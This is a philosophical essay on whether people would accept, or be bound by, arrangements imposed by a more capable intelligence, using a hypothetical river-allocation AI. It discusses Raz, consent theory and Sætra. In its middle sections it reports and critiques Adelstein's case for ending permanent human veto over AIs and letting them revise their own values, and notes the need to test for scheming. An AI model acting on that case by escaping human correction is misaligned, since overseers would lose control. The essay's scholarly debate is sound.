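# Would People Accept Values or Arrangements Chosen by a More Capable Intelligence? Consent, Participation and Legitimacy

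## The question and its main terms

Political legitimacy is the right to rule, as distinct from the power to do so. Philosophers have mostly discussed it for human rulers. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that their theories assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. An intelligence far more capable than any human would break that assumption. It might choose better laws, and perhaps better values, than people could choose for themselves. Would people accept what it chose? Would their acceptance, or the quality of the choice, give it a right to rule them?

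Rousseau (1762) raised this problem in *The Legislator*, a chapter of *The Social Contract*. He argued that discovering the rules best suited to a people calls for a "superior intelligence", and wrote that "it would take gods to give men laws." This intelligence would see every human passion but feel none of them, and it would be willing to attend to our happiness even though its own did not depend on ours.

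He then denied this lawgiver any power to enact laws. Only the general will, meaning the citizens' collective will for their common good, can bind individuals, and nobody can be sure that one person's will agrees with it until the people have voted freely. The people cannot give away their right to make laws, even if they want to. Rousseau's model is Lycurgus, who resigned the throne before he gave his country its laws. Even the decemvirs, the ten men to whom Rome had rashly given both lawmaking and sovereign power, told the Romans to "be yourselves the authors of the laws which are to make you happy".

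In this account, the vote both secures the people's acceptance of the laws and makes the laws binding. Rousseau treats these as one, but his own chapter contains a case in which people might accept laws without being bound by them. He thinks ordinary people cannot follow a wise lawgiver's reasons, and will not see the point of good laws until those laws have already improved them. So founders have credited their laws to the gods, as a way of "persuading without convincing". If this works and everyone votes yes, the people have accepted the laws while being wrong about where they came from, and it is far from obvious that such a vote binds anyone. Rousseau replies that only wisdom, not mere trickery, can hold a people together for long. This addresses how long people will go on obeying, but not whether they have to.

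Later social scientists have mostly studied why people put up with the power of others, while philosophers have asked whether people should. The two inquiries overlap very little, according to *Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an essay that tries to join them.

### Four towns on a river

In a hypothetical case, four towns draw water from one river, and a panel of engineers and town delegates used to set each town's yearly share. For ten years an AI did the same work alongside the panel, and its forecasts of the flow were more accurate than the panel's. Engineers who reviewed each year found that the AI's shares would have left fewer fields dry and fewer households on rations. The provincial government has now dissolved the panel and given the job to the AI, without asking the towns. Under the new shares, the three lower towns gain and the town furthest upstream loses a fifth of its water.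 That town cannot appeal, and if it draws more than its share, the AI closes its sluice.

We also assume that the AI is honestly trying to do the job and has no hidden aims. Rost makes much the same assumption about a milder arrangement, in which a superintelligent system governs one limited domain, humans can override or dissolve it, and they must renew its mandate at intervals. The river AI also governs one limited domain, but humans can't override or dissolve it, and it doesn't need them to renew its mandate.

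The towns can check the AI's record, since anyone with a gauge can measure a river. Rost doubts that people could still check the record of a vastly more capable ruler. Such a system would change the conditions people live under, making it hard to work out what would have happened without it, and it could anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it. The river basin already has a small version of this problem, because with the panel gone, nobody produces a rival set of shares to compare with the AI's.

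### Legitimacy, perceived legitimacy and authority

Suppose the upstream town takes its smaller share without protest. The AI then clearly has power, which the German sociologist Max Weber defined as the probability of carrying out one's will despite resistance. Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, observed that rulers never rely only on habit, affection and material advantage, but also cultivate a belief that their rule is rightful. This belief is perceived legitimacy, which is what surveys and experiments measure. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, call it subjective legitimacy.

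Weber sorted the belief by its grounds: the legality of the rules under which someone gives orders, the sanctity of tradition, or the exceptional qualities of a particular leader, which he called charisma. An AI that people obey for its results fits none of these neatly. Charisma is probably the nearest, and Weber thought it fragile, because followers stop believing in it when the leader stops succeeding. In China, he reports, a drought or a flood could force the emperor to do public penance or even to abdicate, because people took it as a sign that he lacked charisma. People might likewise stop obeying the river AI after one terrible summer, even if it followed ten good years and no forecaster could have predicted it.

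Weber also warned against inferring belief from obedience. People feign loyalty when it benefits them, and they submit out of weakness "because there is no acceptable alternative". The upstream town has no such alternative, so its quiet compliance is very poor evidence that its people think the AI has a right to set their share.

Whether the AI actually has that right is a question about legitimacy in what philosophers call the normative sense. *Political Legitimacy* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts this sense with Weber's purely descriptive one. People can believe in a ruler who has no right to rule, and they can reject a good one. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) cautions that citizens may see an AI system as illegitimate even when it decides well and runs transparently and fairly. The political theorist David Beetham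 took a position between the two senses. He held that a power is legitimate if it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, and that their belief in the power is not enough. In the river case, his test would be whether the AI's rule meets the upstream people's own standard for what entitles anyone to water, such as long use or need.

Legitimacy is also different from justice, though philosophers disagree about how different. John Rawls held that just institutions are always legitimate, but that legitimate ones may be unjust. Philip Pettit holds that a state can impose a perfectly just order in the wrong way and so be illegitimate. Two people could therefore agree that the shares chosen by the AI are fair and still disagree about whether it may impose them.

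Authority is the power to give others a duty to comply. The encyclopedia illustrates Joseph Raz's account of it with a teacher who sets homework and expects her say-so to be a reason for the students to do it. Many rulers claim this power and are obeyed, which makes them de facto authorities, but only a legitimate authority actually has it. If the AI has authority, an upstream farmer who secretly diverts water at night wrongs someone by breaking its ruling. If it has only power, the farmer is taking a risk, and any wrong lies in the harm to the towns downstream. Arthur Applbaum argues that a legitimate ruler makes people liable to its control without necessarily giving them a duty to obey. The older view, which John Locke held, is that the right to rule brings that duty, and it remains common.

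### Input, throughput and output

Researchers often divide perceived legitimacy into parts, using a scheme that came from debates about the European Union. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, separated input legitimacy, which comes from government by the people and its responsiveness to what they want, from output legitimacy, which comes from effective solutions to their common problems. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process in between: whether officials answer for their decisions, whether citizens can see how the process works, and whether it is open to consultation. The river AI has strong output legitimacy but no input legitimacy. Its throughput legitimacy depends on facts not yet given, such as whether it publishes its calculations.

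For Scharpf, the point of legitimacy is to get people to comply with policies that hurt them even when they could easily evade the penalty. The need for legitimacy therefore grows with the interests at stake. The three lower towns hardly need a reason to accept more water, but the upstream town needs a very good reason to comply. Wind farms in Germany are a real example of the same problem, since most people gain from the electricity while a few live beside the turbines. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) cites figures according to which half of the population accepts onshore wind farms in general, but only 35% do when the turbines stand within 500 metres of their homes.

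Scharpf thought that even good output could not fully make up for missing input. Independent central banks rely on more than their results for legitimacy, because an elected legislature gave them their purposes and can ordinarily revoke their independence. The towns have no comparable power over the AI.

The scheme allows more precise questions. In an online experiment with 572 participants, Starke and Lünich compared three ways of setting the EU's budget (politicians alone, an AI alone, and politicians choosing among an AI's proposals) and measured the three kinds of legitimacy separately. It is doubtful that people's motives divide as cleanly. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money at a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30% of it as a tax to organisations on a list of ten. By default, the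 recipient was chosen at random. Participants could pay to switch to a system in which their votes counted, and the more influence the system gave them, the more they paid for it and the less tax they evaded. Most also believed, correctly, that other voters would pick organisations they themselves found acceptable. Engel and colleagues concluded that participants wanted the vote largely as a means of sending the money where they wanted it to go, rather than for its own sake. Similarly, an upstream town that demands a vote on the shares may mostly want to recover its water.

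### Advice, proposals and orders

A superior intelligence can be useful without ruling. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes distinguished counsel from command. Someone who gives counsel argues from the listener's benefit, and the listener has no obligation to follow it, because the harm of ignoring it falls on the listener. A command rests on the will of the person who issues it, and can oblige those who have agreed to obey. Hobbes added that a promise to follow someone's counsel turns the counsel into a command. If the four towns signed a treaty to adopt whatever shares the AI recommended, the AI would be their ruler even if the treaty called it something else.

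But his reason for leaving people free to ignore advice does not apply to the river. The upstream town itself suffers if it ignores good advice about its own wells, but the towns below suffer if it ignores good advice about the river. So advice alone may not be enough there, and someone has to make a binding decision.

Rousseau wanted an arrangement between advice and orders, in which the wiser party drafts the laws and the people ratify them. The AI could propose shares each spring that would take effect only if the towns voted for them, but it imposes them instead. From here on, "imposed arrangement" means a rule or institution that binds people who did not choose it and cannot readily refuse it.

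These roles may be easier to separate in theory than in practice. Rost discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend, but did not let the score determine the sentence. That restriction has an effect because a judge can still weigh the case independently. If the AI were so much more capable that the old panel could never find a sound reason to depart from its advice, the panel's approval would be close to a formality.

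### Imposing values

The upstream town can obey the AI's ruling while thinking it outrageous, but accepting a value requires agreeing with it. Suppose the AI concluded that the marshes at the river's mouth matter more than the orchards upstream, and the province ordered everyone to share that view. People could let the water through and keep their opinions to themselves, but they would not hold the value. Kant wrote in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* that others can force me to act in ways that serve their purposes, but "I cannot be forced to have an end", because to have an end is to make something one's own purpose.

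Kant's claim concerns only force, and schools, propaganda and trusted advisers change what people value by other means. Rousseau's lawgiver has to use such means, since anyone who founds a people's institutions must feel capable "of changing human nature". This is a problem for anyone who treats acceptance as a test, because a survey can detect resentment of a badly imposed water law but will find full agreement with a successfully instilled value, however people came to hold it.

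### Five verdicts on the river basin

Philosophers have given five main kinds of answer to the question of right, and they divide over the four towns as follows.

- If better decisions justify rule, the AI has authority over the upstream town so long as its people would act better on the reasons they already have by obeying it than by judging for themselves.
- Those who hold that only consent can justify rule would say that the shares bind nobody who has not actually agreed to the AI's rule, however good its record.
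- For philosophers who require that power be justifiable to the people under it, the AI may rule only on grounds that every reasonable resident could accept, and superior skill is not enough by itself.
- A republican such as Pettit would call the upstream town unfree even if every share were fair, because the AI could cut off its water and the town has no means of stopping it.
- And if people should author their own arrangements, the towns have lost something that good shares cannot replace, because the settlement they live under is no longer their own work.

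## The view that better decisions justify rule

The idea that skill entitles someone to rule goes back at least to Plato, who compared ruling with medicine. In the *Statesman*, the main speaker, a visitor, argues that knowing how to heal makes someone a doctor even if his patients don't agree to the treatment, and that knowing how to rule likewise makes someone a true ruler even if his subjects are unwilling. Such rulers would be extremely rare. The visitor's young companion remarks that a city of a thousand men could not produce even fifty first-rate draughts players, let alone fifty kings.

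In Plato's *Statesman*, a ruler who has the science of ruling should be as free from written rules as a ship's captain, who keeps his crew safe "not by writing rules, but by making his science his law" (Fowler's translation, 1925). This freedom is conditional, because wise rulers avoid mistakes only as long as they treat the citizens justly and make them better, as far as possible.

Plato complicated the comparison between rulers and doctors in the *Laws*. As *Some of Plato's Views on the Art of Medicine* (2024) summarises the passage, a slave doctor treats slaves, ignores what they tell him and prescribes whatever he thinks best, while a free doctor listens to his patients and prescribes nothing without their consent. Plato used this contrast to argue that lawmakers should begin each law with a preamble meant to persuade people of it. But the law still binds anyone who remains unpersuaded,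 so citizens, unlike the free doctor's patients, cannot refuse.

### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz developed the most influential modern version of the view. In *The Problem of Authority* (Raz, 2006), he describes his subject as "the possible justification of subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate when it helps people act on reasons they already have. A reason here is a fact that counts for or against an action, whether or not the person has noticed it. The theory has three main parts:

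- According to the normal justification thesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) quotes in full, the normal way to establish one person's authority over another is to show that the second "is likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" if he accepts the first's directives as binding and tries to follow them than if he tries to follow those reasons directly.
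- According to the pre-emption thesis, a directive from a legitimate authority replaces the subject's reasons against doing as it requires. It does not merely go into the balance with them.
- Under the independence condition, the matter must be one on which it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself without the authority's help.

Raz added that an authority should base its directives mainly on the reasons that already apply to its subjects. The river AI must therefore set the shares according to the towns' claims and needs and what they owe one another, not to suit the province's budget.

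Pre-emption means that an authority's decision replaces the reasons it was meant to weigh. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member can't reopen the matter by pointing out that slides are fun, because ideally the board has already taken that into account. A court's verdict similarly replaces the arguments made by the two sides. Pre-emption has limits. In the encyclopedia's example, a manager's instruction overrides an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but perhaps not the objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral.

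### A hundred decisions on the river

Suppose the river requires 100 decisions a year. The towns would get 30 of them wrong if they decided for themselves and 5 wrong if they followed the AI. Following the AI would mean 25 fewer wrong decisions a year, so the normal justification thesis favours the AI.

The figures also show why Raz wanted directives to replace people's own reasons. Suppose the towns treat each ruling as a strong opinion and overrule it when they feel sure. Assume for simplicity that every decision is a choice between two options, and that the AI and the towns never err on the same one. They then disagree on 35 decisions, and the AI is right on 30 of those. If the towns overrule it in ten of these cases, chosen no better than at random, they should expect about 12 errors a year instead of 5. Overruling the AI would reduce errors only if the towns were right more than half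 the time when they did it. They might manage that with obvious blunders, such as shares that add up to more water than the river holds, since they can spot those without redoing the AI's work.

The totals don't show whom the AI has authority over, though, because Raz's thesis applies person by person and subject by subject. An authority can bind some people on some matters and not others. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz suggested that a villager who has lived beside a river all his life may not be under the government's authority on the river's navigation and conservation. An upstream farmer who knows her own stretch better than the AI does might claim the same exemption. But she can't work out from that knowledge how much water to leave for three towns she can't see, so she probably does better by following the AI on that question.

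The independence condition doesn't change how many errors the towns or the AI would make, but it can take decisions away from the AI. Suppose 80 of the 100 decisions are about reservoir levels and sluice times, and the other 20 are about how each town lives, such as whether to keep its orchards or turn to a trade that uses less water. The towns would make 20 of their 30 errors on the first group and 10 on the second, while the AI would make 3 and 2. If it is more important for the towns to decide the second group for themselves than to avoid errors, the AI should keep the 80 decisions and return the 20. The total would then be 13 errors, and Raz could consistently prefer that to the 5 errors the AI would make if it decided everything.

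Some of those ten errors may not be errors. Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception* that Raz thought autonomous people partly create their own moral world, because their projects and commitments help define what is valuable for them. A town committed to its orchards may have a reason to keep them that it would otherwise lack.

There is no agreed way to weigh avoiding errors against deciding for oneself, and Placani argues that people may sometimes be unable to compare the two. It is also unclear how much the condition protects a collective decision. A resident with one vote among thousands hardly decides for herself, and she had no more say than that when the panel set the shares.

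### Democracy as a means

Raz's conditions don't include voting. They also leave little room for consent. Kirby reports that Raz thought consent could make the difference only for a government that already came close to meeting the conditions. On such a view, known as instrumentalism, democracy is justified only by its results. The philosopher Richard Arneson defends a pure form of it. He denies that anyone has a basic right to a share of power over other people, and he would choose whichever feasible form of government produces the most just outcomes. An instrumentalist can still strongly support democracy, since elections remove bad rulers without bloodshed and voters know where policies do harm. But if another system reliably produced better results, an instrumentalist would have no reason to insist on voting.

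Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. He starts his argument in *Against Democracy* (2016) from a competence principle, under which it is presumptively unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to seriously harm their prospects, through decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. Brennan thinks citizens can object to an ignorant electorate on the same grounds that a defendant can reasonably object to a jury that ignored the evidence.

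Brennan's principle sets a minimum standard, whereas Raz and Arneson compare the alternatives. If 30 errors in 100 is a respectable record on such an unpredictable river, the old panel was competent, and the principle gives the province no reason to dissolve it. If most of the 30 came from delegates who never read the flow reports, the panel was wronging everyone who depended on it, and would have been even if the delegates had been elected.

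### Sætra's magical decision box

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, applied instrumentalist reasoning to machines. His argument has three premises. The first is that we should judge policies by a society's fundamental moral values, which people must first discover through politics. The second is that governments should carry out the policies that best meet that standard. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and enacting those policies in some areas of science, engineering and economics. Sætra did not think the AI of 2020 was good enough, and asked readers to grant the third premise for the sake of argument.

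To set technical details aside, he imagined a society that finds a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give it goals and constraints, and it returns policies. It outperforms human experts in rigorous tests, and nobody has found a major error, but nobody can work out how it arrives at its policies. He asked whether the society should use it.

He considered five objections: that people need political activity to be satisfied, that they won't see a government they take no part in as legitimate, that machines can't be moral, that nobody could follow the reasoning, and that nobody would be accountable. Most of his replies compare the box with existing governments. Few citizens help make policy now, and politicians already rely on economists whose methods they don't understand. He adds that if computers could never make decisions that affect people's wellbeing, we would have to give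 up self-driving cars and even brake assist.

The reply that existing government is no better has limited force. John Danaher, whom Sætra cites, argues that the opacity of present-day government is no reason to accept more serious opacity. Politicians who can't follow their economists' reasoning can at least dismiss them and hire others.

Sætra's conclusion depends on conditions that partly answer this worry. People must keep control of the fundamental values through a democratic process, and they must be able to intervene when the system fails or scale it back if they want to. He notes that the Covid-19 pandemic confounded many machine-learning models trained on normal behaviour. A human council or the system's producers must also answer for what the system does. He would demand less of the box, because nobody made it, whereas putting a real AI in power also gives power to its makers, many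 of whom want to maximise profits.

The river AI would fail these tests, since nobody can override it. But leaving the values to people and the means to the AI is harder than it looks. If the towns vote to "minimise hardship and treat every town fairly", someone still has to decide how many dry orchards are as bad as one household on rations. Unless the towns fix those trade-offs in advance, and so keep much of the power, the AI will be choosing values through decisions that are presented as technical. Sætra accepts that technical questions are political too. The University of Oslo reports him as saying, more cautiously, that if human involvement in politics really matters to us, we may need new and stronger defences of it.

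### Adelstein's case for handoff

Matthew Adelstein would let AIs choose values as well. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, published under the name Bentham's Bulldog (2026), he argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions and revise their own moral views as they reflect. The essay is a personal guest post from his time as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, and doesn't state Forethought's position.

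He gives three reasons for thinking that AIs could rule better. Evolution did not shape people to be moral, but developers can build AIs with moral aims, so he sees no comparable limit on how virtuous AIs could become. Superintelligent AIs would also be more competent at hard factual problems, such as how to divide resources in space without wasting them on competition. And some threats may develop too fast for any human to respond. He also argues for choosing AIs that engage in moral reflection over AIs that preserve our current values, because nearly every past society committed terrible wrongs that it thought acceptable, and it would be very suspicious if ours were an exception.

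The argument from virtue has the least support. Adelstein says that AIs are already nicer and more reflective than people. His main evidence is that they give reasonable answers to high-stakes questions, which is weak evidence of how a system would behave if it had power. However, he asks for much more before a handoff. He wants strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, either from their behaviour when they could get away with something or from inspection of their internal workings. They should be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, and intelligent enough for the decisions in question. They should also have stable preferences, which he says current models lack, and have done well at something with lower stakes, such as running a company. Finally, there should be a period in which people make the big decisions in consultation with them.

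Adelstein argues against keeping a human veto permanently, comparing it to letting a rank amateur overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison supports leaving decisions to the more capable intelligence as long as it and the humans want the same outcome.

#### Would handoff disenfranchise people?

Adelstein thinks most future minds will probably be digital, and that keeping humans in charge would disenfranchise digital minds on a vast scale. He sees giving them political rights as a liberal reform, which would eventually leave AIs making nearly all decisions because they could be so numerous. He also suggests a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and AIs direct the use of distant resources. He finds it plausible that voting has only instrumental value. He points out that we don't let children vote, or think that people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in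 which treatments researchers develop.

The first of these replies depends on disenfranchisement being a serious wrong, while the last suggests that it is wrong only when it leads to worse decisions. Adelstein can offer each to a different reader, but someone who accepts the last has to drop much of the first. Adelstein would also accept the loss of human control even if it were a real harm, because handoff could benefit billions of beings for every person disenfranchised. But handoff could be worth it on balance without giving AIs a right to our obedience, just as I could be right to break down a door to save a child without gaining any authority over the household.

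#### What if the values look alien?

A wiser AI might pursue aims that we find repellent. Adelstein replies that human values will change beyond recognition over long periods anyway, unless someone locks them in, and that we would not want the ancient Egyptians to have locked in theirs. He would rather the change came from careful reflection than from competition between values for survival. If there are no objective moral truths, he would have AIs seek a compromise among the views that people would reach on reflection. For example, if half of humanity would end up believing that we should maximise total welfare, that theory would get half the seats in an imagined parliament of moral theories.

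Adelstein also argues that we already have reason to follow our better-informed selves. If your drink is poisoned and you don't know it, you have a reason not to drink it, because you would refuse it if you knew. But the drinker already wants to live and only lacks a fact, whereas someone who reflects until they no longer care about the orchards has changed what they want. An AI-written critique that a reader posted under the essay on Forethought's newsletter makes the same objection. Adelstein could answer that if there are moral truths, they are by definition what we ought to care about, so we should give up aims that conflict with them. This answer has force for people who believe in such truths, but for everyone else, the AI's compromise may just be a different set of values from their own.

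### Who certifies the better ruler?

All these arguments depend on someone establishing that the AI decides better. In the river example, the engineers' yearly reviews counted 30 errors by the towns and 5 by the AI. Suppose the upstream town has a prior claim to water through long use, and the engineers left that claim out of their reviews. Suppose the claim settles 20 of the 100 decisions, and the engineers marked the AI right and the towns wrong on all 20. Correcting those marks gives the AI 25 errors and the towns 10, which makes the AI the worse ruler even though the flow data haven't changed.

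Raz saw that his theory needed some way for people to recognise an authority, and wrote, in a passage that Kirby quotes, that "to exist authorities must be knowable". Kirby argues that Raz must then decide whether subjects have to be able to form a reliable belief that the authority qualifies. If they do, it has no authority over people who still sincerely disagree after careful inquiry. If they don't, Raz can no longer claim that people who obey are still relying on their own judgment about whom to follow. Raz insisted elsewhere that a government founded on sound principles can bind people who reject them, and gave Nazis as an example of people whom we need governments to control. This is harder to accept when the people are upstream farmers who have read every review and still think that long use should count.

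Raz's best reply is that people can rely on testimony, as we do for most of what we know and as patients do when they trust a drug trial they haven't repeated. But the testimony must come from someone competent to judge, and there may be nobody competent to assess moral reasoning far beyond the human level. Adelstein suggests surveying professional philosophers, building philosophy benchmarks and requiring AIs from several companies to agree. Agreement is good evidence only if the AIs don't share the same mistakes, and models trained on similar data may well share them. When one reader doubted that AIs could reason morally, Adelstein replied that his claim is conditional and that we should hand off only if we have guarantees. Another reader feared that a company could build a virtuous AI, wait for the handoff and then use its access to rewrite the AI. Even accurate tests before the handoff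 wouldn't rule this out.

Plato's visitor had already run into this problem. He concedes that people must come together and write laws instead, because cities do not produce kings who are outstanding in body and mind from the start, as hives produce their rulers.

The problem is easier where results come back quickly and everyone agrees on how to score them, as with flow forecasts. The towns could also restore the missing comparison by paying a small panel to work out its own non-binding shares each year. Neither the forecast scores nor the panel would show how much weight long use deserves.

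### Binding orders or only reliance?

Suppose the towns could certify the AI beyond doubt. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that the normal justification thesis would still offer "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. For example, a retired guide on the bank might know the rapids so well that any canoeist would do best to follow her shouted instructions. A canoeist would be foolish to ignore her, but she couldn't fine him or demand an apology if he did. The thesis seems to show only that he should rely on her, and authority requires more than that. David Estlund makes the related point that expertise does not by itself confer authority.

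The river AI also enforces its rulings, by closing sluices. The encyclopedia distinguishes the power to impose duties from the liberty to issue orders and enforce them by force, and someone could have good reason to treat the AI's rulings as binding even if it isn't entitled to enforce them. *The Limits of Razian Authority* discusses a similar objection from Scott Hershovitz, that Raz's thesis can't deny legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator. The essay treats this as a stronger objection than the charge that Raz sets no limits on what an authority may order. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues conversely that the theory can't explain why a democratic decision might bind people independently of its usefulness.

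Raz replied in 2010 to a counterexample of Darwall's. In *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, McBride (2011) reads the reply as resting on two principles about knowledge. If so, the reply may bring back the problem of certification. Placani notes that Raz also accepted that his conditions are not always sufficient and that other moral considerations may matter.

A defender of the AI could offer one of those considerations. Unlike the canoeist, an upstream farmer who ignores good guidance harms his neighbours downstream. He owed them their share before the AI existed, but he had no reliable way of knowing how much it was. The towns also need a single set of figures, because four separate calculations, however careful, could allocate the same water twice. If the AI's figures are the best available, the lower towns can reasonably insist that the farmer keep to them.

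This seems to me the best argument for making the AI's shares binding, and it gives superior intelligence a much smaller role. The farmer's duty comes from what he owes his neighbours, and the AI's skill only makes it the right tool for working out how much that is. The AI would have no similar claim to run his orchard, even if it would grow far better apples.

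## The view that only consent can justify rule

A consent theorist can agree that the upstream farmer owes his neighbours water, and even that the AI is the best judge of how much. On this view, though, only his own agreement could entitle the AI to bind him.

Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) gives the classic argument. Locke held that people are by nature free, equal and independent, so nobody can come under another's political power "without his own consent". Those who want a government may form one, since this takes no freedom from anyone who stays out. Each person must agree to join, but those who join accept in advance that the majority will decide and that they will sometimes be outvoted. Locke thought a society that needed unanimous agreement for every decision would collapse within a day, because some people are always ill or busy and the rest disagree.

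Suppose the province held a referendum on the AI and it passed on the votes of the three lower towns. For Locke, the result would bind the upstream town only if its people had already agreed to form one political body with the others. Perhaps they did, when they became citizens of the province. But Locke also held that lawmakers can't hand their power to anyone else, because the people entrusted it only to them. It is debatable whether setting water shares counts as lawmaking.

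Consent also has to be personal. Locke wrote that a father can bind himself but not his son, who is as free as his father once he grows up. This is a problem for a ruler that doesn't die. If every adult on the river agreed to the AI's rule today, and everyone lived sixty years past coming of age, in thirty years half the adults would be people who had never agreed to it.

Very few people have expressly agreed to any government, but Locke argued that people can also consent tacitly. In his view, anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads agrees to obey its laws while there. Only an express promise makes someone a member of the society, and the obligation of someone who has consented tacitly ends when they give up the land and leave. By this reasoning, the upstream farmer consents to the AI by staying on his farm. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a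 Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, reports the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's objection that this makes consent meaningless, since the government then rules those who never agreed in exactly the same way as those who did.

### Hume's ship

Hume's 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract* called consent "the best and most sacred" foundation of government but extremely rare. Hume argued that almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation, and that even in England's Revolution of 1688, a majority among seven hundred people settled the succession for nearly ten million.

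Hume also denied that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. Staying can express consent only if a person thinks the choice is his, and most people believe they owe allegiance by birth. A poor peasant also can't leave if he speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep, and whose failure to jump into the sea doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority.

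The owner of an upstream orchard could move to the next province, whose language he speaks, but he would have to sell an orchard that has just lost a fifth of its water. A newcomer who buys it next year, knowing that the AI sets the shares, comes closer to consenting. Hume thought that a foreigner who settles in a country knowing its laws gives the truest tacit consent. If a single AI governed the whole world, there would be no such newcomers. Locke's argument would then fail too, because he assumed that people who had consented only tacitly could leave and join another commonwealth, or found one on empty land.

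Hume concluded that government must usually rest on something other than consent. One can instead conclude from the same history that most governments have no right to rule.

### Justified but not legitimate

Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, separates two judgments that he thinks most contemporary philosophers treat as one. We justify a state by showing that states of its kind are morally acceptable and better than having no state. Legitimacy is a particular state's exclusive right to impose duties on a particular person and enforce them. It depends on the actual history between that state and that person, above all on whether the person freely consented. Similarly, a company can be honest, efficient and useful to its clients without having the right to bill someone who never hired it. A state can therefore be legitimate over some residents and not others.

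Simmons lists Raz among those who use one argument both to justify an arrangement and to establish a right to rule. On Simmons's view, the fact that the AI makes 25 fewer errors a year helps to justify the arrangement, but it doesn't give the AI the right to rule anyone.

By this test, few if any existing states are legitimate over most of their subjects, and Simmons accepts that conclusion. Mehrwein, in *Stilz and Simmons on Justification, Legitimacy and Coercion*, calls him a philosophical anarchist, but Simmons isn't urging people to bring states down. In the version of the view he prefers, we have moral reason not to undermine a justified state, and usually some reason to support it. The upstream town might then do wrong by wrecking the sluices even though it has no duty to obey the AI as such. A consent theorist also can't object to the AI alone, because the old panel never had every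 resident's consent either.

Kant, who supplied the main rival view, held that nobody's rights are secure without common laws, so everyone has a duty to accept them. On his view, a person who stays outside the law wrongs his neighbours simply by living beside them. Simmons replies that someone who stays out but respects other people's rights is hardly a threat to a society that is already secure. He adds that even if people have a duty to join some society, it doesn't follow that they must obey the particular society they live in.

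The first reply is weak in the river case, because the farmer can't work out alone how much water he owes his neighbours. Simmons himself holds that when others depend on an arrangement, people may decline it only if it can succeed without them, and no scheme for sharing a river works if the town furthest upstream ignores it. The second reply is much better, because the old panel supplied the common rule that the towns need.

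### What valid consent needs

Suppose the province now asks every resident to agree to the AI's rule. Singh lists conditions under which agreement counts. People must act without coercion, hold true and complete beliefs about what they are agreeing to, and be mentally fit and paying attention. The party asking must not mislead them or hold them in subjection. Information, voluntariness, competence and a real option to refuse matter most here.

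People often consent to things they can't follow. A patient can consent to surgery without understanding how the anaesthetic works, provided she knows what the surgeon will do, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. Residents of towns whose water an AI allocates could know similar things, such as the AI's record and the range of shares it has set. But the patient agrees to one operation, while the residents would be agreeing to decisions the AI hasn't made yet. They can do that knowingly only within limits they can check. They could use a gauge to check a promise that no town will lose more than a fifth of its water, but they couldn't check a promise to act for the common good if the AI's reasoning about the common good is beyond human understanding. So people who can't follow a ruler's reasoning may still be able to consent to a narrow role for it, but it is much more doubtful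 that they can consent to an open-ended mandate.

Whether consent is voluntary depends a lot on when it is sought. If an AI already controls a town's water, an agreement the town signs in its third summer of drought looks more like submission than consent. Singh asks whether it is right to rely on the consent of someone who is desperate. A province could avoid much of this problem by asking its towns before it gives the AI control of the water. An AI might also be persuasive enough to talk almost anyone into agreeing, and it is unclear whether such agreement would count as consent.

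Competence to consent is normally a threshold and doesn't depend on the other party's ability, so people can be competent to consent to rule by a mind far above their own. A client who knows no law can hire a brilliant barrister. Consent theorists should be very reluctant to say that the gap in ability makes people incompetent, as children are to sign contracts. Incompetent people need a guardian, who can act without their consent, so this argument would give the superior intelligence the very power consent theorists want to deny it. The threshold can rise with the stakes, though. A twelve-year-old can agree to a haircut but not to a mortgage, and an adult who is competent to let the AI decide when to open the sluices may not be competent to let it redesign the province's constitution.

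On a shared river, the hardest condition to meet is a real option to refuse. If every resident had a veto, one person could block the scheme for everyone. But a treaty could let a town opt out without stopping the others, by guaranteeing it a fixed share of the water based on past use, which engineers could administer with ordinary gauges. The town would lose the benefit of better forecasts but could manage without them. Simmons suggests comparable measures for states, such as several classes of citizenship, a formal choice of membership and help for people who want to emigrate.

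The option to refuse also has to last. If nobody remembers in twenty years how to run the river without the AI, the towns will no longer be able to refuse it, even if the treaty still allows them to. Locke wouldn't have let them withdraw anyway, since he thought express consent binds a person for life unless the government dissolves or expels him. That seems far too strong when the ruler is software that someone may replace next year.

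### Authorising what nobody can explain

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, sets a stricter test by imagining Landru, an AI that drafts policies from data about what citizens want. Its policies are so much better than the politicians' own that the politicians start adopting them unchanged. Eventually the citizens vote in a referendum to let Landru decide everything. Slater stipulates that its laws are the ones the public would favour if fully informed.

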